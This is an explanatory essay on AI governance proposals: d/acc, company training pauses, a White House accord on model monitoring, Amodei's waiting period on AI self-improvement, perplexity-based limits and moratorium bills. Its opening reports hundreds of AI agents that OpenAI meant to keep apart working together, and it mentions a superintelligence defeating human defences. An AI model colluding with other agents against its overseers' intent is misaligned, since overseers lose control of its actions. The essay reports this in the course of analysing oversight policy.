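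A balance of power also requires the AIs to restrain each other. In July, hundreds of agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart worked together. Systems from different companies might be less likely to cooperate. Even if those systems did restrain each other, people could lose influence to all of them at once.

### Defensive accelerationism

In his November 2023 essay "My techno-optimism", Vitalik Buterin proposed speeding up some technologies more than others, to avoid choosing between concentrated control and unrestricted development. He called this d/acc. The *d* stands mainly for "defensive", but also for "decentralised", "democratic" and "differential".

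Buterin asks whether a technology makes it easier for people to protect themselves than to attack others. He thinks places where defence is easy tend to be freer, and gives the example of Switzerland, whose mountains helped its people resist larger neighbours. He sorts defences by what they protect, and prefers those that work without putting anyone in charge, because a central protector could become a ruler.

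| Area | Technologies to speed up | What they defend against |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale physical | Local power supplies, resilient communications | War and the collapse of infrastructure |
| Biological | Cleaner indoor air, early detection of outbreaks, faster vaccines | Natural and engineered pandemics |
| Cyber | Secure hardware, cryptography, software with proofs that it is correct | Hacking and theft |
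| Information | Crowd-written fact checks, prediction markets | Deception and manipulation |

The test is easy to apply to a ventilation system that removes viruses, which protects everyone in a building, whoever released the virus, and is nearly useless as a weapon. Many other technologies are harder to classify. An AI that finds holes in software can help the owner fix them or an intruder exploit them, so its effect depends on who uses it first. A government or funder could favour defence by giving the tool to the owners of important software some months before anyone else.

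D/acc appeals to techno-optimists because it involves building things. As Buterin accepts, it doesn't fully address the risk of a fast intelligence explosion, since a superintelligence might defeat defences that people took years to prepare. In January 2025, he suggested legal liability for harm from AI and, if that proved too weak, a "soft pause" that could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Large AI chips would run only while they received regular approval from several international bodies. The approval would cover all the chips or none, so nobody could use it to favour one country. This would still need a lot of central control, though for one narrow purpose.

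### The pauses and the White House accord

OpenAI had begun to slow down before Amodei's essay appeared. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* on 18 August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. In September, after further security incidents, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. The pauses show that a leading company can stop for a while, but both were short, and OpenAI chose when each would end.

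On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* names the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The companies agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside evaluator, and have a committee of independent directors oversee all of this. The accord isn't legally enforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding".

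Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord appoints no common auditor and specifies no single testing method. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The accord includes part of Amodei's first step, since outside evaluators would check the companies' controls, but it sets no limit on the pace of progress. Zuckerberg had opposed an industry-wide slowdown and could sign without changing his mind. Nadella, who had backed pacing, attended the meeting but did not sign.

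Outside evaluators are limited by the access companies give them. Mowshowitz writes that the companies have given them some access, but not to everything an employee can see, partly to protect trade secrets. Freedom Bunker reports that METR found in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR estimated that perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up came from AI doing AI research. But Anthropic had blacked out most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly.

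### A speed limit on self-improvement

On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), which calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and outlines a law instead. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes the proposed law. Companies would have to assess the risks before training a new leading model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed testers could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk, and every leading company would have to host embedded evaluators. An agency would set capability thresholds that no company could pass without matching improvements in safety, though Amodei proposes no values for them.

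The most original part is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to develop the next one, except for safety work. Suppose the first generation takes 180 days to build its successor, and each later generation takes half as long as the one before. Without a wait, any number of generations would fit into a year. If each generation must be built using the previous one, a 90-day wait allows at most four a year, and a 60-day wait allows six. The rule would slow development only slightly while each generation took many months, but more as the cycle sped up. It would limit how often models improve, but it would not prevent a single very large jump.

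Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that it could grow over time. That wait would still allow 26 generations a year, so for now the rule is mostly a trial. The company has also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay. Sceptics quoted by Freedom Bunker suspect that Anthropic missed its schedule and presented the delay as restraint. Google, meanwhile, had released four models in its Gemini 4 series since mid-October.

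OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, the same day. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. The limits could rise as confidence in safety methods grew. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

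OpenAI suggests basing the thresholds mainly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gave probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on to the *n* tokens that actually came next, its perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

Lower perplexity means better prediction. OpenAI's chief scientist concedes in 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), a Chinese news report, that the measure is hard to compare between companies. One reason is that models split text differently. If one model treats a word as two tokens and gives each a probability of a half, its perplexity is 2. If another treats the word as one token and gives it a probability of a quarter, its perplexity is 4, even though both gave the whole word the same probability. Perplexity also leaves out much of what a model gains by reasoning at length before it answers.

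Some critics want to stop development altogether. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told The Indian Express that regulation was not enough and called for an immediate and indefinite international moratorium on frontier AI. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) describes a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI.

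| Proposal | What it would restrict | Who would decide | Legally binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Nothing directly | Companies, with evaluators they work with | No |
| OpenAI's limits | How far superintelligence exceeds people | Unclear; OpenAI wants shared standards | Unclear |
| Amodei's law | Models that outrun safety, and fast self-improvement | A government agency | Yes |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | Superintelligence, permanently | Congress | Yes |
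| Krueger's moratorium | All frontier development, indefinitely | Governments together | Yes |

If Amodei thinks a pause is infeasible only because China would not join, he should welcome one that China did join, and Mowshowitz asks him to say whether he would. If he would still oppose it, his real reasons are the benefits of AI and his belief that companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz finds little argument for that belief in Amodei's essay.

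### Political money

Both sides have tried to shape who makes the rules. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes strict state laws on AI, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Andreessen's firm and Brockman were among its largest donors. In February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Meta funded its own committees to influence state elections.

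These sums predate the autumn's dispute, and the people behind them don't divide neatly into optimists and safety critics. Brockman helped to fund the campaign against strict rules and later signed OpenAI's call for limits on superintelligence. The two positions could be consistent, since he may want one set of national standards instead of a patchwork of state laws. Amodei, by contrast, wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. The spending weakens the claim that only supporters of safety rules are trying to capture the regulators.

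### How an optimist can accept pacing

A techno-optimist can support pacing AI development without lowering her hopes for AI, as Amodei does. In *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, Rao (2026) recommends pacing even to accelerationists, with the slogan "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". The slogan adapts a military saying, which means that people who hurry make mistakes and lose more time than they saved.

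Nuclear power, Andreessen's own example, supports the slogan. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American utilities ordered almost no new reactors for decades. Rising costs had already reduced orders, but the accident made a recovery much harder. A disaster caused by AI could likewise bring far longer and harsher restrictions than a six-week delay. By the earlier break-even calculation, the six-week delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by about 0.08 percentage points, even if AI would otherwise prevent every death.

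She should care about the terms of a delay. She loses less if it spares narrower medical tools, and everyone can see what would end it if the threshold is published. Amodei's thresholds still lack numbers, so she can't yet tell how long a company might have to wait. She has much less reason to accept a permanent ban, unless she comes to believe that nobody can make superintelligence safe.

Pacing is harder for singularitarians to accept, because limiting how fast machines improve themselves slows the process they are counting on. Those who want the Singularity for humanity's sake can accept a delay of a few years, but an old man who hopes it will save his own life may not live that long.
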